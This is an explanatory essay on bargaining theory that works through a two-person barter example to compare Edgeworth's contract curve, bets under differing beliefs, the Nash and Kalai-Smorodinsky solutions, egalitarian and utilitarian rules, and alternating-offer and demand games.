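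The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also involves a weighted sum, and people sometimes confuse it with the theorem about efficient deals. Harsanyi's theorem concerns someone, such as a trustee, who has to rank all outcomes and lotteries on behalf of a group. Suppose the trustee's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that whenever everyone in the group likes one option at least as much as another, so does the trustee. Then the trustee's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with the same weights in every choice.

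Bill and Jack are two separate agents, so they need no common ranking. They could make a deal with a rate of 1.5 today and another with a rate of 3.5 tomorrow, and each would be efficient among the deals available that day. They might also prefer tossing a coin for the ball to giving it to either man, because the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's trustee could not strictly prefer the coin toss to both alternatives, because the expected utility of a lottery always lies between the utilities of its prizes. The theorem about efficient deals allows Bill and Jack's preference, because it requires only that some weights exist for each efficient deal, and these may differ from one deal to the next.

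### Edgeworth and the indeterminacy of contract

Mutual consent can bring Bill and Jack to the frontier, but it can't decide between two points on it. Both gain by moving from no deal to (14, 4), but Bill would then refuse to move to (12, 5), and Jack would refuse to move from (12, 5) to (14, 4).

Edgeworth discovered this in 1881, while correcting the economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons considered two traders who each start with the whole stock of one good, and tried to work out how much of each good would change hands. He assumed that every unit trades at the same ratio, and that each trader keeps trading until the last small amount received is worth as much to them as the last small amount given up. This gave him one equation per trader. Two equations can determine two unknowns, so Jevons thought the traders would arrive at a unique rate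 of exchange.

Edgeworth replied in *Mathematical Psychics* that these equations describe people trading in a market, where everybody faces the same price. Two isolated people face no market price and only have to reach a contract that they cannot both agree to change. To find such contracts, Edgeworth plotted each possible contract as a point on a plane, with Crusoe's payment to Friday along one axis and Friday's labour along the other. From any point, Crusoe will accept a small step only if it falls on one side of a certain line, and Friday has a similar line of his own. As long as the two lines cross, some steps are acceptable to both men. They stop when the lines coincide and the steps each man would accept lie on opposite sides.

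This is one equation instead of two, so its solutions form a curve, which Edgeworth called the "contract-curve". Its points correspond to those on the frontier. Edgeworth also derived the curve by holding Friday's utility fixed and making Crusoe's as large as possible. For any number of people, this method leads to a weighted sum of their utilities that no small change to the contract can increase. The weights appear in the book as "indeterminate multipliers", and the equation does not determine their values.

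Edgeworth concluded that "contract without competition is indeterminate". HET Website explains that this means nobody can predict which point on the curve the two people will choose, not that they will fail to trade. The conclusion depends on how Edgeworth thought people bargain. Patience, persuasiveness and attitudes to risk might well make some points more likely than others, but he considered these factors outside economics. He also disliked them, and called the outcome of bargaining "a throw of a die loaded with villainy". According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, he wanted arbitrators to choose the point with the largest total utility instead, which would require comparing one person's utility with another's.

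The economist Alfred Marshall agreed that barter is generally indeterminate, but thought that buying and selling for money usually is not. If each trader values a little extra money the same however much they already have, they will keep trading until the good is worth the same amount of money to both. Edgeworth replied in 1891 that this determines how much of the good changes hands, but not how much money. If the numbers in the table of Bill's and Jack's goods were dollars, the book would go to Jack and the pen, toy, knife, ball and box to Bill, while the other three goods could go to either. The men would gain $18 in total, but they would still have to agree on a payment to divide it between them.

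### More traders, fewer deals

Competition can rule out a deal that two people on their own might accept. Suppose a second Bill and a second Jack arrive with the same goods and preferences as the first pair, and each Bill values a second pen as much as the first. Both pairs are about to make the deal worth (18, 0). One Bill can instead trade with both Jacks. He gives the book to one and the whip and the bat to the other, lets them toss a coin for the ball, and receives both pens, both toys and both knives. He gains 32 instead of 18, and each Jack gains 0.5 on average instead of nothing.

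The Bill without a partner will have to offer the Jacks better terms. The Bills can keep undercutting each other until the deal is worth about (14.9, 3.1) to each pair. At the other end of the range, the Jacks compete for the Bills in the same way, which rules out deals beyond about (6.6, 6.8). The range of deals is therefore much smaller with four traders than with two, and it excludes even the deal worth (6, 7).

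This applies Edgeworth's argument to Nash's example. In *Mathematical Psychics*, each new pair of traders makes new alliances possible, such as two workers with three employers, and these eliminate more of the curve at both ends. As the number of traders grows without limit, only the outcomes of a perfect market remain. For the Bills and Jacks, the range shrinks toward (12, 5), where each man sells the goods he values less at the going prices and the proceeds exactly pay for those he values more. Nash recommends the same swap, although his solution and the market outcome do not coincide in general.

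Earlier models had assumed that traders take prices as given. In *Some recent interpretations of Mathematical Psychics*, Creedy (1980) credits Edgeworth with deriving this behaviour from competition instead, and with showing how much the number of competitors matters. Economists neglected this part of Edgeworth's book until 1959, when Martin Shubik connected it to game theory. They now use the term "the core" for the set of deals that no group of traders can improve on by trading only among themselves.

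If traders on both sides combine into groups of equal size that each bargain as one, the outcome becomes as uncertain as if each group were a single trader. If all the workers join one union and all the employers join one association, the two sides are back in the position of Crusoe and Friday. When only one side combines, the newly possible deals are better for that side than the earlier ones. Edgeworth used this result against writers who denied that unions could raise workers' total pay.

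### When the agents disagree about the facts

Everything so far assumes that Bill and Jack agree about probabilities. Suppose instead that somebody is about to toss a bent coin. Bill is 75 percent sure it will land heads, and Jack is 75 percent sure it will land tails. They know each other's opinions, and neither has any private information that would change the other's mind. They can still agree on the swap worth (12, 5), but they can do better by letting the exchange depend on the coin.

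The weighted sum now contains each man's expected utility according to his own beliefs. Suppose the exchange rate is again 2.5. Bill gives heads a probability of 0.75, so each unit he gains after heads adds 0.75 to the sum. Jack gives heads a probability of 0.25, so each unit he gains after heads adds 2.5 times 0.25, or 0.625. The rate after heads is therefore 0.625 divided by 0.75, or about 0.83, and the same calculation gives a rate of 7.5 after tails.

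| | Rate | Jack ends up with | Gains to Bill and Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.83 | the book | (20, −2) |
| Tails | 7.5 | everything except the pen | (−2, 9) |

Bill expects to gain 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 2 = 14.5, and Jack expects to gain 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 2 = 6.25, so each expects to do better than at (12, 5). In effect, they have added a bet to the barter. The man who loses the bet ends up worse off than with no deal, so the agreement must still bind them after the coin has landed.

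Critch proved the general result for two parties who build a machine to act for them over many steps. Under an efficient policy, the machine evaluates each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. Each time it observes something, it multiplies the weight on each party's utility by the probability that party had assigned to the observation. Weight therefore shifts towards whoever predicted better. If Bill and Jack tied their deal to several independent tosses of the coin, and neither changed his opinion about the coin, every head would divide the rate by 3 and every tail would multiply it by 3.

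In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that applied the same weights whatever it saw could not give both of them an expected value this high. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem require the parties to start with the same beliefs.

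Rewarding the better predictor follows from efficiency alone and requires no principle of justice. The parties agree to it in advance because each expects to predict better, though they cannot both be right. To someone who thinks the coin is fair, the deal that depends on the toss is worth 9 to Bill and 3.5 to Jack on average, less than the 12 and 5 they would get from the plain swap. Whatever the true probability of heads, at least one of them would have done better on average with the plain swap.

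Bill might change his opinion and no longer want to bet if he knew that Jack had watched the coin land many times. Critch suggests that a party in Bill's position might instead accept a lower weight in exchange for the other party's information, but leaves open how the two would make such a trade.

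## Do principles of fairness single out one deal?

Efficiency leaves Bill's gain anywhere between 0 and 18. To narrow this down, we can ask how agents should settle such disputes in general. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal for every feasible set and no-deal point. Nash listed a few properties, or axioms, that such a rule should have, and proved that only one rule has them all. Later writers started from other axioms and arrived at other rules.

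Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining solution. It can be a prediction of what rational agents will agree on, in which case it is only as good as its description of real negotiations. It can also be advice to the agents or to an arbitrator, in which case it has to be fair or at least useful. Nash meant his solution as a prediction, although he also described the resulting deals as "fair bargains". An axiom may suit one reading or one kind of negotiation but not another.

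### Nash's axioms

Nash's efficiency axiom requires that no feasible deal be better for both agents than the one the rule picks. Scale invariance requires that the rule pick the same deal when we measure an agent's utility in a different unit. Nash built this requirement into his definition of utility, but later writers list it as a separate axiom.

Symmetry applies when the two agents are in identical positions, so that for every feasible pair of gains, the reversed pair is also feasible. The rule must then give both agents the same gain. Nash used this axiom to express equal bargaining skill.

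Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the rule picks a deal from a set, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, the rule still picks the same deal. Nash reasoned that two people who would agree on a deal when all the deals were available should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the deals they were not going to make.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the no-deal point. For Bill and Jack, the product is 56 at (14, 4), 60 at (12, 5) and 42 at (6, 7). A lottery does not give a higher product. If they toss a coin for the ball, their expected gains are (13, 4.5) and the product is 58.5. So the Nash solution is the swap worth (12, 5). Doubling Jack's utilities would double every product, so the same swap would still have the highest one.

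### Why the product?

Nash's proof that the product follows from the axioms is short. The first step is to divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, which scale invariance allows, so that the swap with the largest product lies at (1, 1). On the new scales, the two gains never add up to more than 2. For example, (14, 4) becomes (1.17, 0.8), which adds up to 1.97, and (6, 7) becomes (0.5, 1.4), which adds up to 1.9.

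This follows from the swap having the largest product of gains. Suppose some feasible deal gave the men 1 + a and 1 + b, with a + b greater than zero. They could then hold a lottery that gives them that deal with a small probability e and otherwise the swap, which is worth 1 to each. The product of their expected gains would be (1 + ea)(1 + eb), or 1 + e(a + b) + e²ab. When e is small enough, the last term is too small to cancel e(a + b), so the product is greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product available, so no such deal can exist.

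Now suppose Bill and Jack have more options than they really do. Let the options fill a large square that encloses the feasible set, with one side on the line where the gains add up to 2 and with the two men in identical positions. Some of these deals are impossible in the real problem, such as one that gives Bill 24 in the original units and Jack nothing. Here symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires the largest equal gains, so the rule must pick (1, 1).

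Finally, we remove the imaginary deals. Since (1, 1) is still feasible, independence requires the rule to keep choosing it. In the original units, this deal is (12, 5).

We can see what each axiom contributes by dropping it. Without efficiency, a rule that always picked no deal would satisfy the remaining axioms. Without scale invariance, so would a rule that picked the deal with the largest total gain, apart from ties. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, a family of rules remains, in which each agent's gain has its own exponent in the product. If we square Bill's gain and leave Jack's as it is, the swap worth 14 to Bill and 4 to Jack scores 784, while the one worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack scores 720. Economists call these exponents bargaining power, but they summarise an agent's advantages without explaining them.

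### Are the irrelevant alternatives irrelevant?

The most disputed axiom is independence. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Barry Nalebuff gives the example of Abe and Bea, who have to divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds. Each of them values every bite equally until they have had enough. The Nash solution gives them half each, so Abe gets 75 percent of what he wants and Bea only 50 percent.

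The proof starts with the case in which Abe wants the whole serving. The two are then in identical positions and take half each. Half each is still possible when Abe wants less, so independence requires the same division. Nalebuff finds this unsettling because Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted.

The same thing can happen in the barter. Suppose a new law prohibited every deal in which Jack gained more than 5. The Nash solution would still be (12, 5), so Jack would get the most he could under the law, and Bill would get two thirds of his maximum of 18.

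In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that takes these hopes into account. It starts from the largest gain each agent could get without making the other worse off than with no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest gain. It gives Abe two fifths of the broccoli and Bea three fifths, so each gets 60 percent of what they want.

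Bill's best hope is a gain of 18, and Jack's is 8.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient deal that gives each man the same fraction of his best hope, is worth about (11.17, 5.28), or 62 percent of each best hope. They can carry it out by making Nash's swap with a lottery that gives Jack a 14 percent chance of keeping the knife. If the new law capped Jack's gain at 5, his best hope would fall to 5, and the solution would move to about (14.09, 3.91), or 78 percent of each man's best hope.

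Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity, which requires that an agent not lose when new deals become possible and the other agent's best hope stays the same. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose a neighbour's help made one additional deal possible, worth (11, 5.75). The best hopes would still be 18 and 8.5. The product of the gains at the new deal is 63.25, so the Nash solution would move there, and Bill's gain would fall from 12 to 11. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to about (11.53, 5.44), which gives both men more than it did before.

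The proof that only this rule satisfies the new list of axioms also uses a symmetric problem, but a smaller one. We rescale the gains so that each man's best hope is 1, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives each man 0.62. We then keep only four outcomes and the lotteries over them: no deal, the two deals in which one man gets 1 and the other nothing, and the deal worth 0.62 to each. The two men are now in identical positions, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must give each of them 0.62. Putting the other deals back changes neither best hope, so monotonicity requires that neither man lose. Since the deal is efficient, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the rule must still give each man 0.62.

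Independence and monotonicity both sound reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both together with Nash's other axioms. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that among the rules that satisfy those other axioms, only Nash's is independent and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic. So the disagreement is about whether a deal that nobody expects to make should affect which deal is chosen. One argument against this is that under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Jack gains just because a deal worth (0, 8.5) is possible, even though Bill has no reason to accept it. A possible reply is that Jack gives up more by settling for 5 when he might have had 8.5 than when 5 was the most he could get.

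### Equal gains and the largest total

Both solutions avoid comparing Bill's utility with Jack's, but two other well-known rules depend on such a comparison. The egalitarian solution gives both agents equal gains over the no-deal point, measured in stated units. On the numbers in Nash's table, this is (6.75, 6.75), which Bill and Jack can reach if Jack has a seven-eighths chance of keeping the knife. The utilitarian rule picks whatever deal has the largest total gain. Here the largest total is 18, and every deal from (18, 0) to (14, 4) has it, so the rule allows Jack to gain anywhere from nothing to 4.

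Kıbrıs explains that under the egalitarian solution, no agent ever loses when new deals become possible, even if the agents' best hopes change. Neither of the scale-invariant solutions has this advantage. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for example, repealing the law that limited Jack's gain to 5 would raise Jack's best hope and reduce Bill's gain from 14.09 to 11.17.

Another way to treat the agents equally is to equalize their sacrifices instead of their gains, where a sacrifice is how far an agent ends up below the best he could hope for. At about (13.67, 4.17), each man sacrifices 4.33.

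The table below shows how doubling all of Jack's utilities, which doesn't change what he wants, affects each rule. The last column converts Jack's gain back into the original units, so that the same numbers always represent equally good deals.

| Rule | Gains to Bill and Jack | Gains after we double Jack's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.17, 5.28) | (11.17, 5.28) |
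| Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) | (10.8, 5.4) |
| Equal sacrifice | (13.67, 4.17) | (11.4, 5.2) |
| Utilitarian | (18, 0) to (14, 4) | (14, 4) to (12, 5) |

The doubling hurts Jack under the egalitarian rule, because he now reaches any given number with fewer goods. It helps him under the utilitarian rule, because each good he receives now adds more to the total. These rules make sense only if the units have a meaning that both men accept.

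Money can supply a common scale for comparing utilities. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two traditions in bargaining theory. In one, which goes back to Nash, we can't meaningfully compare the sizes of different agents' utilities. In the other, utilities measure what each agent would be willing to pay, so we can add them up or make them equal.

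If the numbers in Nash's table were dollars, and Bill and Jack could pay each other, most of the disagreement between the rules would disappear. Nash observed that his solution then gives both sides the same profit, which here is $9 each out of a total of $18. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-sacrifice rules also give $9 each, and the utilitarian rule allows it. The rules can select different deals when the agents have no money, or when an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many.

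Scale invariance can also be a principle of justice. Rachmilevitch interprets it to mean that your share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, so you cannot take advantage of someone who happens to be willing to pay little. Others might think a fair deal should reflect intensity, and they would then have no reason to accept the axiom.

The Nash solution agrees with the rules that compare utilities if we choose suitable units. If we multiply Jack's utilities by 2.4, Nash's swap becomes (12, 12), which has both equal gains and the largest total. Harsanyi showed in 1959 that such units always exist. This doesn't prove that they are the right units for comparing Bill with Jack, since they would change if the men had other things to trade.

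### Bargaining over the principle

Each list of axioms leads to a definite answer, or nearly so, but the answers differ. On the original numbers, Bill does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by equal sacrifice, Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains. Jack's ranking is the reverse, because every deal in the table is efficient. Two people who agreed to settle their dispute by a principle of fairness could therefore still disagree about which principle to use, since each would prefer the one that gave them the better deal.

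Nalebuff describes such a negotiation from his own experience. His company was dealing with one about 2,000 times its size, which eventually bought it. The larger company could buy ingredients much more cheaply and so save $5 million. It argued that since money mattered less to it, it needed $4 million to gain as much satisfaction as the smaller company would from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it should find it easy to give up $4 million. The larger company was appealing to equal gains and the smaller one to equal sacrifices.

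The agents could bargain over which principle to use. Kıbrıs describes a game, proposed by Eric van Damme in 1986, in which each agent names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions pick different deals, any deal that gives an agent more than his own solution gave him is removed, and both agents apply their solutions again to the deals that remain.

Suppose Bill names the Nash solution and Jack the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Bill is then asking for 12 and Jack for 5.28, so these are the most each can get in the next round. The Nash solution is still (12, 5), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (11.64, 5.12), then to (11.84, 5.05), and so on towards (12, 5), so Jack gets no more than if he had named the Nash solution. Van Damme proved that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name the Nash solution.

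But this procedure works by making deals unavailable, so it favours a rule that ignores unavailable deals. It would not persuade someone who already rejected independence. It also could not resolve every dispute. If Jack named the egalitarian rule, he would ask for 6.75 and Bill for 12 however often they repeated the procedure.

A more modest approach is to look for limits that several principles share. Rachmilevitch suggests that no agent should get less than the least he would get under any legitimate rule. If Jack complained about a deal that met this standard, Bill could name a legitimate rule under which Jack would do no better. Rachmilevitch takes the legitimate rules to be the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-sacrifice ones. A scale-invariant rule that responds smoothly to small changes in the feasible set then meets the standard in every problem if and only if it gives each agent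 at least the smaller of his Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky gains. For the barter, this means at least 11.17 for Bill and at least 5 for Jack.

Nalebuff reaches similar limits by weakening independence. His version applies only when removing deals leaves both agents' best hopes unchanged, and it ignores deals that leave either agent worse off than no deal. Together with Nash's other axioms and a continuity condition, it narrows the possible deals to the part of the frontier between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the relative utilitarian solution. The relative utilitarian solution rescales each agent's gains so that reaching no deal counts as 0 and the agent's best hope counts as 1, then maximises the sum. For Bill and Jack, this gives an exchange rate of 18 divided by 8.5, or about 2.1, which again selects the swap worth (12, 5).

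So Bill's gain now lies between 11.17 and 12, whereas efficiency alone allowed anything from 0 to 18. This reduction is large, but it depends on the barter as well as on the axioms. In the broccoli example, the same limits allow Abe anything from two fifths of the serving to the two thirds he wants. The limits also rule out the egalitarian deal in the barter, because they depend on scale invariance. Someone who believes that Bill's and Jack's utilities are comparable as they stand could still insist on that deal, (6.75, 6.75).

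### Recent attempts to choose a rule

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) tries to justify a single rule from a new starting point, the idea that an arbitrator should choose as a rational individual would. Suppose an arbitrator must award an indivisible item to one of two people who both want it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both require a coin toss, but a rational arbitrator, like Harsanyi's trustee, cannot strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results.

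Peitler therefore requires that a deal that is best without lotteries remain among the best when lotteries are allowed. Together with several more familiar axioms, including scale invariance and a weakened form of independence, this requirement leads to the relative utilitarian solution. In the single-item case, that solution allows the arbitrator to give the item to either person.

Many people would find the coin toss fairer. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of a public toss, which is valuable in itself if people care about having had a chance. To exclude that value, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. Peitler's argument is strongest for an arbitrator who has to rank the outcomes, and weaker for Bill and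 Jack, who don't need a common ranking.

Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) instead supports the Nash solution. It adapts Adam and Ehud Kalai's method, explained in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), for splitting a game into a cooperative part, where both players always receive the same amount, and a competitive part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each game has only one such split. The game's value to each player is the highest payoff the two can reach in the cooperative part, plus what that player can secure in the competitive part.

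Suppose the gains in the choice about the book and the pen are in dollars, and the men can pay each other. The swap gives Bill 8 and Jack 3, which we can split into a cooperative part of 5.5 each and a competitive part that transfers 2.5 from Jack to Bill. If we split the other three outcomes in the same way, the best outcome in the cooperative part is 5.5 each. In the competitive part, both men do best to keep what they have, which gives each of them 0. So the value is 5.5 each, and Bill should pay Jack $2.50 after the swap.

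The 2025 article makes a similar split for bargaining solutions and bases an axiom on it. The Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies this axiom. The result therefore assumes that the agents' utilities are not comparable. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also scale-invariant, so its defenders would have to reject this axiom.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, compare the two agents without relying on arbitrary units. They score a policy for each agent by the share of all possible policies that the agent likes no better, so a score of 0.9 means the agent likes the policy at least as much as 90 percent of them. The compromise is the policy that maximizes the lower of the two agents' scores.

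In one of their examples, two agents must choose a point between 0 and 1. The first would like 0.1 and the second 0.5, and the second agent dislikes a move to the left twice as much as an equal move to the right. The compromise is 0.375, where both agents score 62.5 percent. It is closer to the second agent's favourite than the midpoint of 0.3 is, because the second agent finds points to the left of 0.5 less acceptable.

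Echenique and Núñez work with infinitely many policies, but earlier writers had applied the same idea to finite lists, where it only requires counting. Of the 512 policy pairs in the barter, Bill finds 442 no better than the swap worth (12, 5), and Jack finds 445 no better. To raise the smaller of these counts, a deal would have to give Bill at least 14 and Jack at least 5, and no feasible deal does. So the compromise without lotteries is again Nash's swap, even though this rule ignores how strongly the men prefer one deal to another.

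The main assumption is that there is a right way to count policies. Suppose one councillor wants a square park to be as large as possible and another wants it as small as possible, with sides of at most 100 metres. The compromise is a park with sides of 50 metres if we count by the length of a side, but about 71 metres if we count by area, since half the maximum area is 5,000 square metres. Echenique and Núñez prove that changing the way of counting can make any efficient policy the compromise, except those that give one of the agents exactly what it wants most. They have not yet derived the rule, or a way of counting, from axioms.

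The rule also doesn't depend on what happens without a deal, so it could pick a policy that one agent would refuse. It suits two parties who have to settle on something, like the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus in Echenique and Núñez's main example. Echenique and Núñez propose a procedure that leads to the compromise even if whoever imposes the procedure knows nothing about the parties' preferences. Caesar offers a set of policies, and Bibulus either picks one or answers with a set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar wants a number between 0 and 1 to be low and Bibulus wants it to be high, Caesar should offer everything from 0 to one half. If he offered less, Bibulus could answer with an equally small set at the top of the range.

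Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which deal a society can sustain as a social norm with the least enforcement, rather than which deal is fair. Suppose two people can together make a product worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. A norm against stealing works only if the penalty covers the difference between 60 cents and the smaller of the two shares. The penalty must be worth 30 cents if they split the dollar 70–30, but only 10 cents if they split it evenly, so the even split needs the least enforcement.

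Other kinds of enforcement favour other rules. Suppose that one person's utility is the amount of money received and the other's is its square root, and that either may try to grab more than the norm allows. If every attempt, large or small, has the same chance of ending the cooperation and leaving the offender with nothing, a person who breaks the norm may as well try to take the whole dollar. The larger the fraction of the whole dollar's utility that the norm already gives a person, the smaller the chance of failure needed to deter them. The chance needed to deter both people is smallest when the norm gives them equal fractions, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. It gives the second person 38 cents and requires a 38 percent chance that an attempt will fail, while an even split would require 50 percent.

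If taking a little extra carries almost no risk and the risk grows with the amount taken, people are tempted to take slightly more than their share. The norm that is easiest to enforce must then balance the value of an extra cent against the value of everything a person already has. This leads to the Nash solution, which gives the second person 33 cents.

Instead of axioms about how the deal should change from one problem to another, Tatur's approach assumes that societies end up with the norms that cost least to enforce, and that the two people differ only in their preferences. If stealing cost one of them 5 cents in the first example, the split that costs least to enforce would give that person 47.5 cents and the other, who is better at stealing, 52.5 cents.

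Even without knowing how a society enforces its norms, we can narrow the range of possible deals. Tatur proves that a deal cannot be the easiest norm to enforce, under any form of enforcement, if one person would be more willing than the other to take every gamble for a larger share. For the two people dividing the dollar, this limits the second person's share to between 29 and 50 cents.

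## How do procedure, patience and attitude to risk change the deal?

The fairness principles pick a deal without describing how two agents would reach it. Another way to narrow the frontier is to specify the rules of a negotiation, including who may make offers and what happens after a refusal, and work out what self-interested agents would do under them. Nash tried this in his second bargaining paper, in 1953, and economists now call the approach the Nash program. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, see it as a complement to the axioms. Real negotiations rarely follow rules as exact as those of a game, but the games help show which bargaining solution suits which kind of negotiation. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, describes the program as still active.

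### Ultimatums

The simplest rule lets one agent make a single offer, which the other can only accept or refuse. If Bill makes the offer, he asks for the deal at his end of the bargaining range, worth (18, 0). Jack has no reason to refuse, and Bill can add a little extra to make sure he accepts. If Jack makes the offer, he can get the deal worth (0, 8.5). If they tossed a coin to decide who makes the offer, they would get (9, 4.25) on average, which is worse for both than the swap worth (12, 5).

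The same happens with money. Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, imagines $100 that will vanish unless two people agree at once on how to share it. One makes an offer, and the other can only accept or reject it. The proposer offers a penny and keeps $99.99.

Jack might try to prevent this by announcing that he will refuse any gain below 5. If Bill believed him, Bill's best offer would be (12, 5), and Jack could not gain by changing his plan, so this is an equilibrium too. But Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, explains that the threat is not credible. Once Bill has offered Jack 4, Jack would lose 4 by refusing. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept that Reinhard Selten introduced. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is the best response to the other's from every point the negotiation could reach, including points it never reaches.

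Adding a second round can reverse the result. In the lecture course *ECO2030* (Osborne 2018), the person who refuses the first offer can make a final one. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing a dollar and Bill makes the first offer. If a dollar in the second round is worth as much to Jack as a dollar now, he can refuse whatever Bill offers and then demand the whole dollar. If it is worth only 80 cents to him now, Bill can offer him 80 cents at once and keep 20.

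With more rounds, the division depends on how much each refusal destroys. In another of Usher's examples, two people take turns making one offer a day, and the pie shrinks every evening. It loses one tenth of its original size on the first evening, then two tenths, three tenths and four tenths, after which nothing is left. We can work backwards from the last day:

| Day | Pie left | Proposer must offer | Proposer keeps |
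|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On each day, the proposer has to offer what the other person could get by waiting until the next day, but can claim the slice that would disappear if the offer were refused. The two therefore agree on the first day, and the person who proposes first gets 0.4, the sum of the slices that would disappear on the evenings after their own offers (0.1 and 0.3).

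### Simultaneous demands

In the Nash demand game, both agents name their demands at the same time. If a feasible deal would meet both demands, each agent gets what they demanded. Otherwise they get the no-deal point. If Bill demands 12, the most Jack can get is 5, and if Jack demands 5, the most Bill can get is 12, so these demands are an equilibrium. The demands that match any other efficient deal in the bargaining range are also an equilibrium.

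Reaching no deal is also an equilibrium. If Bill demands 18, Jack can't get anything whatever he demands, so he loses nothing by demanding 8.5. Bill then loses nothing by demanding 18. The agents may also choose their demands at random. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) mentions equilibria in which each player demands either 30 or 70 percent of a pie. In equilibrium, each demands 30 percent with probability 3/7, so about a third of the time both demand 70 percent and get nothing.

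Nash found that slight uncertainty about what is feasible removes nearly all of these equilibria. Suppose Bill and Jack do not know exactly where the frontier lies, so demands close to it may turn out to be incompatible. Asking for a little more then increases what each man gets if the demands are compatible, but also his risk of getting nothing.

Suppose their demands are (13, 4.5), on the part of the frontier where Bill loses 2 units for each unit that Jack gains. An extra 0.2 for Bill is about as risky as an extra 0.1 for Jack. But it would raise Bill's gain by only 1.5 percent, while the extra 0.1 would raise Jack's by 2.2 percent. So if Bill is content with his demand, Jack must want to ask for more. At (9, 6), Bill loses 3 units for each unit that Jack gains, so an extra 0.3 for Bill is about as risky as an extra 0.1 for Jack. These would raise their gains by 3.3 percent and 1.7 percent,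 which gives Bill more reason to ask for more. The incentives balance only near (12, 5), the Nash solution.

Nash proved that this happens in general. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium in which the agents have some chance of agreeing approaches the Nash solution. It also remains an equilibrium for both agents to demand so much that they cannot agree. Binmore defends the assumption of uncertainty by arguing that nothing in life is ever quite certain.

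Rasmusen builds a simpler game on a similar idea. Each player chooses how tough to be, and they share the pie in proportion to their toughness. The probability that the talks collapse is their total toughness divided by 12. In equilibrium, both choose a toughness of 3, so they split the pie equally if they agree, but the talks collapse half the time. The equilibrium split is equal because a player with the larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and so less reason to be tough. If the risk of collapse stays low at first and then rises steeply with toughness, the players almost always agree, and they still split the pie equally.

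### Taking turns without a last round

In most negotiations, someone who refuses an offer can make a counteroffer. Ingolf Ståhl studied games in which two players take turns making offers until a last round, which we can solve by working backwards from that round. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a version with no last round, which we can't solve that way.

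Suppose Bill and Jack are again dividing a dollar, and Bill makes the first offer. Each refusal delays the next offer by one period. Bill's discount factor, d1, is the value to him now of a dollar he will receive one period later. Jack's discount factor is d2, and both are less than 1.

After two refusals, Bill is back where he started, so we can look for an equilibrium in which each man makes the same proposal every time. Let x be the share Bill keeps when he proposes, and y the share Jack leaves him when Jack proposes. Bill should offer Jack just enough to make him indifferent between accepting now and getting 1 − y a period later, so

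1 − x = d2 × (1 − y).

Jack should likewise offer Bill what he could get by waiting to propose x himself, so

y = d1 × x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

If d1 is 0.9 and d2 is 0.8, Bill's share is 0.2 divided by 0.28, or about 0.71. He offers Jack 29 cents. If Jack refused, he could get 36 cents one period later, but that is worth only 29 cents to him now, so he accepts at once.

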